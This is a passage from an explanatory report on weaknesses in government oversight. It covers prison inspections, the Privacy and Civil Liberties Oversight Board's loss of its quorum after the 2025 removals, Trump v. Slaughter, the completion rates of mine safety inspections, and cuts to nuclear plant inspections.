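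Full inspections suggest that lasting improvement is uncommon. In 2025–26, only three of 34 men's prisons had a better score for respect than at their previous inspection. Scores for purposeful activity had stayed the same or fallen at two-thirds of the prisons. In December 2025, inspectors found that Swaleside had not fully resolved any of their concerns from 2023. HM Inspectorate of Prisons (2026) found that Long Lartin, another high-security prison, had also left too many old concerns unaddressed, several of them still priorities. A prison can make real progress without its score changing, since each test covers many things and has only four grades, but this is unlikely to explain so many unchanged scores.

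### Whether oversight can work without powers

Many people conclude from this record that advisory bodies are useless, and the boards themselves provide some of the evidence. The Independent Monitoring Boards acknowledge in *A system stuck in decline* (2026) that many of their most serious concerns repeat those of the past decade. Pia Sinha, who runs the Prison Reform Trust, a charity, argues in its *PRT comment* (2026) that successive ministers and the prison service have too often "noted and ignored" the boards' warnings.

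Harmondsworth is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim. Inspectors had no more power there than at Swaleside, yet the centre acted on most of their findings. Derwentside, a removal centre for women, also responded systematically to earlier concerns, particularly about how it supervised the use of force. Access and a public report were enough at both centres, where someone was also willing and able to make the changes.

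These successes and failures don't show how much difference oversight makes in general, because inspectors visit every prison and there are no uninspected prisons for comparison. Inspections could be making every prison somewhat better without these reports revealing it. A prison that deteriorates between two inspections may have deteriorated more slowly because staff expected the second one.

If inspectors had power over spending, an inspector who ordered new boilers at Lincoln would be taking the money from another prison, perhaps one with more dangerous faults that she had not visited. She would also end up inspecting the results of her own decisions. Ministers have to weigh the needs of every prison, which is a fair reason to leave spending decisions with them.

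A smaller power would avoid most of this. For each serious concern, the law could require the minister either to set a date and a budget for the remedy or to refuse publicly and give a reason. The minister would keep control of the money but could no longer accept a recommendation and then leave it unfunded. Some governments would refuse more often, but that would still be an improvement, because Parliament and the press can challenge a refusal more easily than a vague promise.

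Even an advisory body needs an enforceable right to information, because the case for relying on access and publicity fails if the institution controls the access. In immigration detention in 2025, monitors reported delays, questioning and sometimes refusals when they asked for information they were entitled to. They could publish a complaint about this, but not the information withheld from them.

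### How to tell that nobody is acting on reports

Repeated recommendations are the clearest sign that findings are not being acted on. Suppose inspectors raise ten concerns at one visit and eight at the next, and five of the eight are old. The prison has failed to resolve 50 percent of the original concerns, and repeats make up 63 percent of the new report. The first figure is the better measure of the prison's response, because the second also depends on how many new problems the inspectors found. Either figure can fall if inspectors merge several old concerns into one, so each concern should keep its own number and starting date from one report to the next. The age of the oldest unresolved concern is also worth publishing, for the same reason as the longest wait for an inspection.

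Late replies are easy to count, and a growing delay suggests that the minister is giving reports lower priority. The content of replies is just as important. If a reply cites a contract, a strategy or a forthcoming review but gives no date by which anything will change for prisoners, the concern should count as unanswered. At Low Newton, the board's concern would stay open until women stopped arriving in such a state, however many letters the escort service had sent.

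Inaction is hardest to detect when a recommendation has been accepted and nobody checks whether it was carried out. Suppose a prison accepts 12 recommendations and reports that it has completed nine, or 75 percent. Inspectors then check six of the nine at random and find that only three are complete. If half of all nine are complete, the prison has completed four or five of the 12, or about 38 percent. The prison has stopped working on the four or five it wrongly believes are done, which makes them more worrying than the three it admits are unfinished.

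Managers can fail to follow up properly on even the most serious recommendations. After a death in custody, the Prison and Probation Ombudsman, a separate investigator, recommends ways to prevent another. In 2025–26, inspectors found that managers at half of the prisons where there had been a suicide were poorly overseeing whether staff carried out these recommendations.

Records kept by the staff whose work is in question are not enough evidence to close a recommendation. Boards found missing and falsified entries in the files of prisoners at risk of suicide or self-harm, whom officers are supposed to check regularly. At Belmarsh prison, a week of spot checks on camera footage in May 2025 suggested that officers had carried out only half of their checks on these prisoners thoroughly and on time.

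## Keeping members, money and legal standing

An oversight body that criticises powerful people gives them a reason to disable it, and they can do so without repealing the law that created it. They can leave seats empty until the board lacks a quorum, remove its members, or withdraw its budget or staff. If an official created the board by order, a later official can end its charter.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is the clearest American example of a board that lost its power to act while the law that created it stayed in force. It reviews how counterterrorism programmes, including secret surveillance, affect privacy and civil liberties, and its members can read classified material. The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, but it has had only one since January 2025.

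### From White House office to independent board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in 2004, on the advice of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The board was part of the president's executive office. Its members had no fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them at will. *Trump’s Sacking of PCLOB Members Threatens Data Privacy* (Nojeim and Lorenzo Perez, 2025) reports that the White House made more than 200 changes to a draft of the board's first annual report to Congress, by the American Civil Liberties Union's count. The edited report left out statements about the disputed detention of people as material witnesses and about the board's need for the president to make agencies cooperate. Lanny Davis, a Democrat on the board, resigned in protest.

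In 2007, Congress passed a law that moved the board out of the president's office and deleted the words that put members under his supervision and let him dismiss them at will. The law required Senate confirmation, set six-year terms, and allowed no more than three members from the president's party. But it did not specify who could remove a member or on what grounds, and the outcome of the current lawsuit over the board depends on how the courts interpret that omission.

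The new board then had no quorum for five years, because two presidents and the Senate were slow to fill it. It reached a quorum in August 2012, ten months before Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the extent of the agency's surveillance. The board investigated the bulk collection of Americans' phone records and found no case in which it had prevented an attack. The board's report contradicted the intelligence agencies' claim that bulk collection had stopped many attacks. Congress banned the practice in 2015, though the report was not the only cause, since Snowden's leaks had already made bulk collection controversial.

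| Period without a quorum | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| 2007 to August 2012 | 5 years |
| January 2017 to October 2018 | 20 months |
| Summer 2021 to February 2022 | 7 months |
| January 2025 to November 2026, and continuing | 22 months |

The board has lacked a quorum for about nine of the 19 years since Congress rebuilt it, and about 29 percent of the time since August 2012. Only the latest gap began when a president fired members. Slow appointments were the main problem, as they were for India's prison boards.

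### How often a five-seat board loses its quorum

A board with five seats and a quorum of three can't act when three, four or five seats are empty. Suppose each seat is empty a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the others. The share of time without a quorum is then

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five empty seats. When *p* is 0.3, they are 0.132, 0.028 and 0.002, which add up to about 16 percent.

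| Time each seat is empty | Time without a quorum |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |

Short delays in filling seats do little harm, but longer ones quickly raise the risk that a board will lose its quorum. Raising the vacancy rate from 20 to 40 percent makes that more than five times as likely.

Real vacancies are rarely independent, since a new president may remove several members at once, or the Senate may stop confirming nominees. Suppose a five-seat board needs three members for a quorum, each seat is empty 30 percent of the time, and three of the seats always fill and empty together. The board lacks a quorum exactly when those three seats are empty, so it can't act 30 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent if vacancies were independent. Terms that expire together have the same effect, which is why many laws stagger them.

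An empty seat also makes the board easier to disable. The board needs three of its five members for a quorum, so it can lose two members when full but only one when a seat is already empty. PCLOB had four members in January 2025 because the Senate had not acted on a nomination President Biden made in June 2024. Donald Trump removed three of them, though removing two would have been enough to stop the board from acting.

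### The removals of January 2025

On 21 January 2025, a White House personnel official emailed members of the board, telling them to resign within two days or be dismissed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, a summary of the resulting lawsuit, reports that two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, refused. Trump had nominated both in 2018. Accounts date the firings between 22 and 27 January, but they agree that all three Democrats were gone and that the only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican who serves part-time.

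LeBlanc and Felten sued in February, alleging that the firings were meant only to deny the board a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated civil liberties. On 21 May, a district judge in Washington ruled that the removals were unlawful and ordered the board to treat both men as members. He found that Congress had implicitly protected them when it made the board independent. He reasoned that a nonpartisan board of experts could not do its job if the president could fire its members at will (Nextgov/FCW, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025).

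For 41 days the board had exactly three members, enough for a quorum on paper. On 1 July, the D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended the ruling while it considered the government's appeal. Its order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) held that the government would probably win, because a law must use very clear language to limit the president's power to remove officials, and the board's law has none. Courts have occasionally inferred a limit for officials who decide cases as judges do, but PCLOB only analyses and advises. LeBlanc and Felten objected that the board could not perform its legal duties without them. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had let removals at two other boards stand for the time being despite the same objection.

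Both sides rely on Congress's 2007 changes to the law. The members' lawyer argues that Congress showed its intent by deleting the words that let the president dismiss members at will, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*. The Justice Department finds it implausible that Congress, while rewriting so much of the law, meant to limit removals but didn't say so, as MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reports. The government's reading fits better with how courts usually interpret such laws, but the members' reading better explains why Congress, having just seen the White House edit the board's report, deleted those words.

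The court was due to hear the appeal in October 2025 but postponed it to wait for a Supreme Court case on the same power. The court heard the argument in November 2026 and has not yet ruled.

The delay has already eliminated much of what the members could win. Felten's term expired on 29 January 2025, days after his removal, and the law let him stay for at most one more year, until January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs to January 2028, so he could rejoin Williams on the board if he won now, but the board would still be one member short of a quorum.

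### What the board can do without a quorum

In October 2024, three months before the removals, PCLOB still had a quorum and set rules for operating without one. Its *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024) lets staff continue some of the work.

| Task | One or two members left | No members left |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new board investigation | No | No |
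| Publish a report on a project begun with a quorum | Yes, as a staff report, if every remaining member approves | No |
| Give advice in the board's name | No | No |
| Ask the Attorney General for a subpoena | No | No |
| Brief Congress on current and past projects | Yes | Yes |

A staff report must make clear that no quorum approved it. The staff can request documents for existing projects, but if an agency refuses, they can't take the refusal to the agency's head. Individual members may still testify to Congress and give advice in their own names.

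The rules have kept some work going. The staff published a report on Section 702 in April 2026, 18 days before the law was due to expire. Section 702 lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. In *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*, a Just Security interview from soon after his removal, LeBlanc had listed it among the projects on which the board could no longer report. The others included facial recognition at airports, the FBI's use of publicly available information, and searches of travellers' phones at the border.

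Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the watchdog's staff found Section 702 valuable and recent reforms effective. The staff also worried that the FBI had become too hesitant to search the communications of some Americans that are swept up under Section 702. The ACLU dismissed the watchdog's report as the work of one member hostile to civil liberties. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a blog post in favour of renewing the law, praised the report for its detail and for finding that the FBI followed the rules on searches for Americans' information 98.5 percent of the time.

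The number of these searches shows why a board needs members who disagree. The intelligence agencies' own figures, reported by Nextgov/FCW, show that searches rose 34 percent, from 5,518 in 2024 to 7,413 in 2025. The blog post describes the searches as continuing to drop dramatically, from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, but the whole fall came in the first year. The later rise does not prove misuse, and the 2025 total is still far below the 2023 one, but the rise does weaken the concern that agents were becoming ever more reluctant to search. The board had no Democratic members to attach a dissent with the yearly figures.

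The one-member board has also criticised the government. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, a later staff report found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour and has little effect on where the bureau puts its resources.

The more serious problem is that reports need unanimous approval. If two members from different parties remained, this rule would protect both sides, but a sole remaining member can veto every report. She can also restrict what the staff work on. A president who removes all but one member therefore chooses who holds that veto, and if that member also leaves, the staff cannpublish any oversight reports.

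The staff will also run out of projects, because they can publish reports only on those begun while the board had a quorum. If they had six and finished two a year, they would have none left after three years. Programmes that began after January 2025 would never get a board investigation, though the public knows least about them.

### The arguments over a president's power to remove

While the board's case was pending, the Supreme Court decided a larger one, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates competition and protects consumers. By law, the president could remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners without claiming any of these grounds. The Court upheld his power to do so by six votes to three and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials.

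The majority argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president so that voters know whom to blame for how it is used. The FTC makes rules, sues companies and collects billions of dollars in penalties under more than 80 laws. In the majority's view, if the president can't dismiss the people who do this, voters can't hold anyone they elected responsible. The majority added that officials who are independent of the president often serve members of Congress instead. It also saw no clear limit to the other side's position, since a Congress that could protect FTC commissioners from dismissal could do the same for the heads of most government departments.

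The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution never mentions removal and that independent agencies date back to 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). They also objected to an exception the Court made the same day for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The majority justified the exception by the bank's distinct history, but the dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

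The accountability argument is strong for an agency that can fine a company but much weaker for a board that can only report. PCLOB can't make rules, sue anyone or stop a surveillance programme, and a president who disagrees with its advice can ignore it. Voters also need to know what the government has done before they can blame anyone for it, and they are less likely to find out if the president can dismiss whoever tells them. LeBlanc worries that members will in future expect to lose their jobs for drafting an opinion the administration dislikes.

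Protecting members from removal has a drawback even here, because a member with poor judgement who had done nothing bad enough to justify dismissal could stay for six years with access to the country's secrets. The staggered terms and the limit on each party's seats reduce that risk, because one such member can't control the board. For a board that can only publish, the protection is probably worth the remaining risk.

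*Trump v. Slaughter* may allow that choice, because the Court left open whether the president must be able to remove officials who exercise no executive power. In an earlier case about two labour boards, the appeals court in Washington had suggested that protection from removal might survive for agencies with "purely advisory functions", according to the National Law Review. LeBlanc and Felten must show both that Congress protected them and that the Constitution allows it. Congress could explicitly protect future members by adding one sentence to the law, but a president who wanted to keep the power to remove them could veto it.

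### Bodies with weaker legal protection

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major computer intrusions, lacked even PCLOB's statutory protection. It was set up under an executive order, so the Department of Homeland Security was able to disband it in 2025 without Congress repealing a law. A later president who wanted the board back would have to create it again rather than fill empty seats.

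A statute would have made that harder, but it can't guarantee that a body has staff. In 2025 the same department moved to close its civil-rights office and its ombudsman for immigration detention, both established by statute, by dismissing almost everyone who worked there. Even if the law requires an office to investigate complaints, most won't be investigated when only a handful of people remain to read them. The closure of the detention ombudsman was particularly damaging because the department's inspector general had found serious weaknesses in the inspections that remain.

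A president can also remove every member of a board. *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, July 2026) examines the consequences of Trump's decision to do this to the bipartisan commission. Removing everyone avoids the accusation that the president kept only his allies, but if the agency's rules resemble PCLOB's, nobody is left to approve even a staff report.

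These cases suggest that a body created by executive order is the easiest to abolish, because a president can end it with one signature. An office created by statute can still lose its staff without a change in the law if it has a single head and depends on a department's budget. A board with several members, fixed terms and its own statute is harder to disable, but Trump disabled PCLOB within about a week of taking office.

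### Safeguards and what they protect against

| Safeguard | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Members stay until replaced | Slow appointments | Does not stop a president from firing them |
| Several appointing authorities | One official leaving every seat empty | The others may also fail to act |
| Funding from fees | Budget cuts and shutdowns | Needs someone to charge |
| Staff power to continue work | Loss of a quorum | Staff may need approval to publish |
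| Limits on removal written into the law | Political dismissals | Courts may strike them down |

**Holdover terms.** Letting members stay after their terms expire is a small change that can greatly reduce the time a board spends without a quorum. Suppose members serve six years and each replacement arrives two years after a term ends. Each seat is then empty for two years in every eight, and if vacancies are independent, a five-seat board lacks a quorum about 10 percent of the time. If members can stay for one extra year, each seat is empty for only one year in eight, and the board lacks a quorum less than 2 percent of the time. PCLOB's law already allows the extra year, but this did not help Felten because the president removed him before his began.

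**Several appointing authorities.** If the president chose only two of the five members and congressional leaders from both parties chose the other three, he could dismiss his own appointees and the board would still have a quorum. Maine's experience suggests that the other authorities may defer to him anyway. The courts might also let him remove members he didn't choose. The Congressional Research Service notes that *Trump v. Slaughter* raises this question for lower-ranking officials whom department heads or courts appoint. Splitting appointments this way is safer for an advisory board, because it exercises less of the power that the Constitution reserves to the president.

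**Funding from fees.** Fees can keep inspections going through a government shutdown, as they do for medical laboratories, but they suit regulators of businesses better than watchdogs over government, such as PCLOB, which have no industry to charge. Congress could instead fund PCLOB for several years at a time, so that a shutdown or a budget cut in one year would not stop its work. Neither fees nor multi-year funding would have replaced the three members it lost.

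**Staff power to continue work.** The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, had no quorum for nearly a year after Trump fired one of its members in January 2025. National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026) reports that its regional offices still investigated some complaints and held workplace elections, but only the board could issue final decisions. The board regained its quorum in January 2026. Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) reports that its first published decision after that confirmed that regional directors could keep using their delegated powers if it lost its quorum again. This was sensible because the board had only the three members it needed for a quorum, and one member's term was due to end that August.

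An oversight board could give its staff similar powers in advance. It could approve a programme of investigations for the next three years and let the staff publish the results even if no members remain. It could also let remaining members add a dissent to a staff report but not block it. PCLOB's approval rule gives members more control over quality, but it makes the staff's work depend on whoever the president has left in place. A board has to make this choice while it has a quorum. Without one, PCLOB's staff may draft new official policies but can't finalise them.

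**Quorum size.** If each seat on a five-seat board is empty 30 percent of the time, lowering the quorum from three to two would cut the board's time without a quorum from 16 to 3 percent. It would also let two members of the same party speak for the whole board. The Congressional Research Service suggests high quorums as a way for Congress to restrain agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the Senate could stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm its members. That makes sense for an agency that fines companies or makes rules, but a high quorum on an oversight board helps the people it oversees, who benefit when it can't act.

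**Outsiders who rely on the board.** An outside party that would lose something if the board stopped working might also help protect it. The European Commission relied partly on PCLOB's reviews when it decided in 2023 that companies could send Europeans' personal data to the United States under a new agreement. In October 2024 it said it would watch appointments to the board closely. The removals came three months later. Nojeim and Lorenzo Perez warned that Europe's top court could now strike down the agreement, which would make data transfers harder for companies such as Google and Meta. In July 2026, Williams was still discussing the board's role in the agreement with a European commissioner, and four of the five seats were still empty. The threat of losing the agreement has evidently not been enough to make the president fill them, although he could restore the quorum by appointing two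 more Republicans without exceeding the party limit.

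## Where required inspections are carried out on time

An American aircraft may not lawfully fly if its inspection lapses. This consequence is automatic, whereas the United States will lose its data agreement with Europe only if European officials or judges decide to end it.

### Aircraft and boilers

Under the eCFR's *§ 91.409 Inspections*, no one may operate an aircraft unless it has had an annual inspection in the past 12 calendar months and an authorised person has approved its return to service. An aircraft that carries passengers for hire also needs an inspection every 100 hours of flying. Large aircraft and some others have their own inspection programmes. The pilot must check before each flight that the inspection is current, according to AOPA's *Legal Briefing*, a pilots' association column.

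Aircraft owners lose the use of their aircraft if an inspection lapses, but they can prevent this by paying an authorised mechanic. Inspections therefore don't depend on a government agency having enough staff. Some pilots may still fly after an inspection lapses, and one who flies alone from a private airstrip may never get caught. But anyone who investigates a crash will find the lapse in the maintenance records.

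Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their own auditors, with poor results. An aircraft owner has a better reason to want an honest inspection because he may be in the aircraft when a part fails, whereas a factory's neighbours breathe most of its smoke. That reason is weaker when the owner rents the aircraft to other people.

The aircraft rule also keeps small delays from adding up. An aircraft may exceed the 100-hour limit by up to 10 hours, but only to reach a place where a mechanic can inspect it, and the extra hours count towards the next 100. If it arrives at 106 hours, the next inspection is due after another 94. A similar rule for nursing homes would let inspectors arrive at 17 months instead of 15, but would require the next inspection within 13 months.

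The cost of boiler explosions gave owners and insurers a reason to inspect. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a boiler explosion that killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first of the TÜV inspection organisations. An insurer that must pay for an explosion has good reason to inspect the boiler first, and it can refuse to cover an owner who won't allow an inspection.

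This history is only a short example in an opinion piece, so it can't show how many explosions the inspections prevented. Insurance also works best when the institution has to pay for the harm it causes, and a prison that injures a prisoner may pay nothing unless he can find a lawyer and win his case.

### How American mines caught up

A mine can keep operating even if its inspector doesn't come, so the miners bear the risk. The law that created the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) in 1977 requires it to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year, and every surface mine at least twice. MSHA did not complete all these inspections in any of its first 30 years.

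The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) missed 147 inspections at 107 of the country's 731 underground coal mines in fiscal 2006, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Underground Coal Mine Inspection Mandate Not Fulfilled Due to Resource Limitations* (2007). About 7,500 people worked at those 107 mines. MSHA replied that most of the missed inspections were at mines that were idle, abandoned or not producing coal. The auditors checked and found that 71 percent of the missed inspections were at mines that had been active for the whole inspection period.

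Money was part of the problem. Between fiscal 2002 and 2006, the budget for coal inspection rose less than 1 percent while labour costs rose 7.7 percent. The number of inspectors fell from 605 to 496, although mining companies were using more large coal-cutting machines. But the differences between districts suggest that money was not the only cause.

| District | Inspectors per coal-cutting machine | Underground coal mines | Inspections missed |
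|---|---|---|---|
| Southern West Virginia | 0.44 | 165 | 125 |
| Eastern Kentucky | 0.51 | 176 | 5 |
| Western Kentucky | 0.52 | 15 | 0 |
| Central Kentucky and nearby states | 0.53 | 97 | 0 |

Southern West Virginia had the fewest inspectors for its workload, but eastern Kentucky was not much better staffed and missed only five inspections. Headquarters could have moved inspectors between the two districts. It required districts to report quarterly on why they had missed each inspection and how they would prevent another miss, but none of the seven districts that missed inspections explained how they would prevent more. Headquarters could not show that it had used the reports to reassign anyone.

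Mine disasters in West Virginia, Kentucky and Utah killed 28 people in 2006 and 2007, according to Claims Journal (2013). The inspection backlog grew at first, because MSHA needed separate teams to investigate the accidents and to review its own conduct, and many team members were coal inspectors. But the disasters also led to more funding and new staff. MSHA began hiring in July 2006, and in October 2007 it started a "100 Percent Plan", which sent inspectors to understaffed districts for two weeks at a time and paid for overtime while the recruits trained.

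The plan worked within a year. In fiscal 2008, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) completed every required inspection for the first time in its 31-year history (EHS Today, *MSHA Completes 100 Percent of Annual Mine Inspections*, 2008). Overtime cost $10 million (Insurance Journal, 2008). MSHA hired 360 new coal inspectors but had a net gain of only 169, because more than half of the new hires replaced people who had left (MSHA, *MSHA By-The-Numbers*).

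The number of lives the extra inspections saved is less clear. The death rate in coal mines fell by 36 percent between 2006 and 2008, but 2006 was an unusually bad year, and the 2008 rate was still about 18 percent higher than in 2005, when MSHA was losing inspectors. Penalties also roughly tripled in 2008, which makes the effect of the inspections harder to isolate.

### What a 100 percent completion rate leaves out

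The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) still reports completion rates at or near 100 percent, but auditors have repeatedly found inspections missing. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) estimated that MSHA failed to complete 1,589 required inspections from fiscal 2018 to 2021. In at least 982 of these cases, an inspector visited a mine that turned out not to be operating, and MSHA accepted the visit in place of an inspection. MSHA argued that an attempted inspection could replace a completed one, but the auditors objected that the inspector had not seen the whole mine.

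The missing inspections equal about 2 percent of the 78,598 inspections that the auditors analysed. The true number may be higher, since the data were too poor for the auditors to calculate the full total. Even so, MSHA has a far better record than the agencies that inspect nursing homes.

MSHA also has some control over how many inspections count as required. In *Statement of Wayne D. Palmer* (2026), the head of MSHA told Congress that the agency completed its mandatory inspections in 2025, with 20,054 at 12,289 mines. Two inspections at each mine would have come to 24,578, and underground mines need four. The difference probably reflects mines that open for only part of the year, where MSHA's policy requires fewer inspections or none. The policy is reasonable, but the inspector general notes that the law does not mention such exceptions. In January 2026, he criticised MSHA for eliminating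 required inspections at 176 mines, according to AIHA's *OIG to Audit Mine Rescue Response, Workplace Violence Efforts* (2026).

Government Executive (2025) reports that the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) claimed a 100 percent completion rate without inspecting mines in the U.S. Pacific territories. MSHA now notes in a footnote that its figures for surface mines exclude those territories, where it plans to fully implement inspections in fiscal 2027.

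The funding problem of the early 2000s may be returning. According to the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), its enforcement funding rose by about 0.5 percent between fiscal 2022 and 2026. For 2027, the agency has requested 5 percent less than in 2026 and 46 fewer enforcement posts, although it expects mining to increase. In a letter asking Congress for more money, the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2026) says MSHA's total number of inspections has fallen by 5 percent and inspectors are travelling and working overtime to complete the mandatory ones. MSHA may be able to maintain its completion rate for mandatory inspections for a while by cutting other work. But its *FY 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* says a new inspector needs about two years of training, so the agency could not quickly replace inspectors who leave.

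### Disasters at mines that inspectors had visited

MSHA carried out all seven required inspections at Utah's Crandall Canyon mine in the seven quarters before it collapsed in August 2007. The collapse killed six miners, and three rescuers also died, according to Government Executive's *IG* (2007). The inspector general's audit found that a supervisor had judged one of the inspections incomplete and unsatisfactory, and that another lacked records of six critical checks. In the last inspection before the collapse, the inspector had dated some forms, including one on the mine's roof support plan, about four months before the inspection began and could not explain why.

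MSHA objected that inspectors should spend their limited time finding hazards rather than completing paperwork. A missing form does not prove that an inspector skipped the check, but without the form, a supervisor can't tell whether the inspector looked at the roof. All seven visits count as complete either way.

The explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia on 5 April 2010 killed 29 miners, the most killed in a US coal mine disaster in nearly 40 years. Methane ignited and set off coal dust, which carried the explosion through the mine. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (2012) concluded that the mine's operator and its parent company, Massey Energy, caused the disaster by violating basic safety standards.

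The mine was in the same southern West Virginia district that had missed 125 inspections in fiscal 2006. By 2010 the main problem was what inspectors overlooked during inspections. In the 18 months before the explosion, they left parts of the mine unexamined and missed flaws in its ventilation plan, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA review describes enforcement mistakes at UBB*. WRTI (2012) reports that they also missed dangerous coal dust and did not test whether the operator had spread enough crushed limestone, which helps stop coal dust from exploding. The district's new managers did not know about recommendations made after a similar methane leak in 2004, because MSHA had not kept them on file.

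Fox News' *MSHA missed problems at doomed W.Va. mine* reports that MSHA's internal review attributed the agency's failures to earlier budget cuts, inexperienced inspectors and weak management, but found no evidence that those failures caused the disaster. MSHA had an obvious interest in reaching that finding, but the conclusion is consistent with the findings about Massey, since inspectors can miss a chance to prevent an explosion that someone else causes.

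The 100 Percent Plan may have contributed to inspectors' inexperience by filling many empty posts with recruits, though leaving them empty would have been little better. An agency under pressure to complete every inspection can also save time by making each one less thorough. Repeat checks like those in the Gujarat experiment would show how many serious hazards inspectors were missing.

### Inspectors who work at nuclear plants

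The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) permanently stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the United States, and larger specialist teams visit from regional offices. A plant can't easily prepare for people who are there every week, and residents can follow a repair from the first report of a fault to the final test.

Residents may also become too friendly with the staff they see every day. They may start to accept a fault because the staff do, or hesitate to report a manager whose children go to school with theirs. Moving residents to another plant every few years would reduce this risk, but each newcomer would need time to learn the plant. Visits by regional teams also help because their members have no such friendships.

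The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is now reducing its inspection visits. In February 2026, its staff proposed changes that could cut annual hours of direct inspection by 38 percent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The commission adopted revisions the following month. Resident inspectors will do more targeted inspections, and regional teams will visit less often and in smaller numbers, according to the society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026).

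Inspection hours had already begun to fall. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that each inspection procedure sets a minimum and maximum number of items to check. Inspectors used to aim for a number in between, but in 2025 the NRC told them to do the minimum. If a procedure allows 10 to 20 checks of safety valves and inspectors normally did 15, they would now do 10, a third fewer, and the inspection would still count as complete.

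The NRC defends the cuts by saying that plants have performed well for years. It reviewed inspection findings, emergency shutdowns and other safety data before making the changes, and it says the changes will let inspectors concentrate on the most important risks. This may be right, but the inspections it is cutting may account for some of the good performance. The commission could test this by cutting hours at half of the plants first and comparing them with the rest. The revisions will also lead inspectors to report fewer minor findings, so a fall in findings over the next few years will not show that plants have become safer.

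The NRC is also giving up control of the mock terrorist attacks it stages at each plant every three years to test the guards. By 2028, the plants' owners will run these drills while the NRC observes. *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, objects that Congress required the NRC to lead the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. An owner who runs the drill has a reason to make it easy to pass, even with the NRC observing.

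### Why some timetables hold

The inspections of aircraft and mines differ from those that lapse in several ways.

| | Who loses if an inspection is missed | Who pays for inspections | Number of sites | Political weight of those at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | The owner, who may not fly | The owner | Very many | Some, through owners' and pilots' associations |
| US mines | Miners | Federal taxpayers | About 12,700 | Considerable after a disaster |
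| US nursing homes | Residents | Taxpayers | About 15,000 | Little |
| Indian prisons | Prisoners | State governments | About 1,400 | Very little |

Having many sites does not by itself prevent a country from inspecting them on time. Inspecting 15,000 nursing homes every 15 months takes about 12,000 inspections a year, and MSHA did more than 20,000 in 2025, though a nursing home probably takes longer to inspect than a small gravel pit. The number of sites matters more for resident inspectors, because placing two in every nursing home would require 30,000 people.

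An agency can also inspect on time without being funded by fees. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) caught up on its required inspections because Congress and the agency spent more after the mine disasters. It depends on annual funding from Congress, as nursing-home inspection does, and it sent inspectors home during the 2013 government shutdown.

Political influence probably explains more of the difference between mines and nursing homes. An explosion kills many miners at once, and their families and union can demand to know when an inspector last came. Neglect in nursing homes usually kills residents one at a time, and often nobody can say whether an inspection would have saved them. The uninspected mines in the Pacific offer some support, since people in those territories have no voting representative in Congress. But the islands are also remote, which makes inspections expensive.

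MSHA also had the advantage of being a single national agency. It could move inspectors from Pennsylvania to West Virginia for two weeks, and Congress could hold it responsible for one completion rate. More than 50 separate agencies inspect nursing homes, so Virginia can't simply borrow inspectors from a state that has caught up. Hiring contractors partly solves this problem, as it did in Kentucky.

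### Automatic consequences for places that cannot close

A rule like the one for aircraft would harm nursing home residents, because closing a home with an overdue inspection would force frail people to move, perhaps far from their families. Even with a two-year limit, Alabama would have had to close 85 percent of its nursing homes in October 2026. A prison would be even harder to empty, because the courts would keep sending people there.

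Closing a nursing home over a missed inspection would also punish the wrong party, because the home can't make a state inspector come. An aircraft owner, by contrast, can hire a mechanic when an inspection is due. A state could even close a home it disliked by failing to inspect it. Any automatic consequence should therefore fall on someone who can arrange the inspection.

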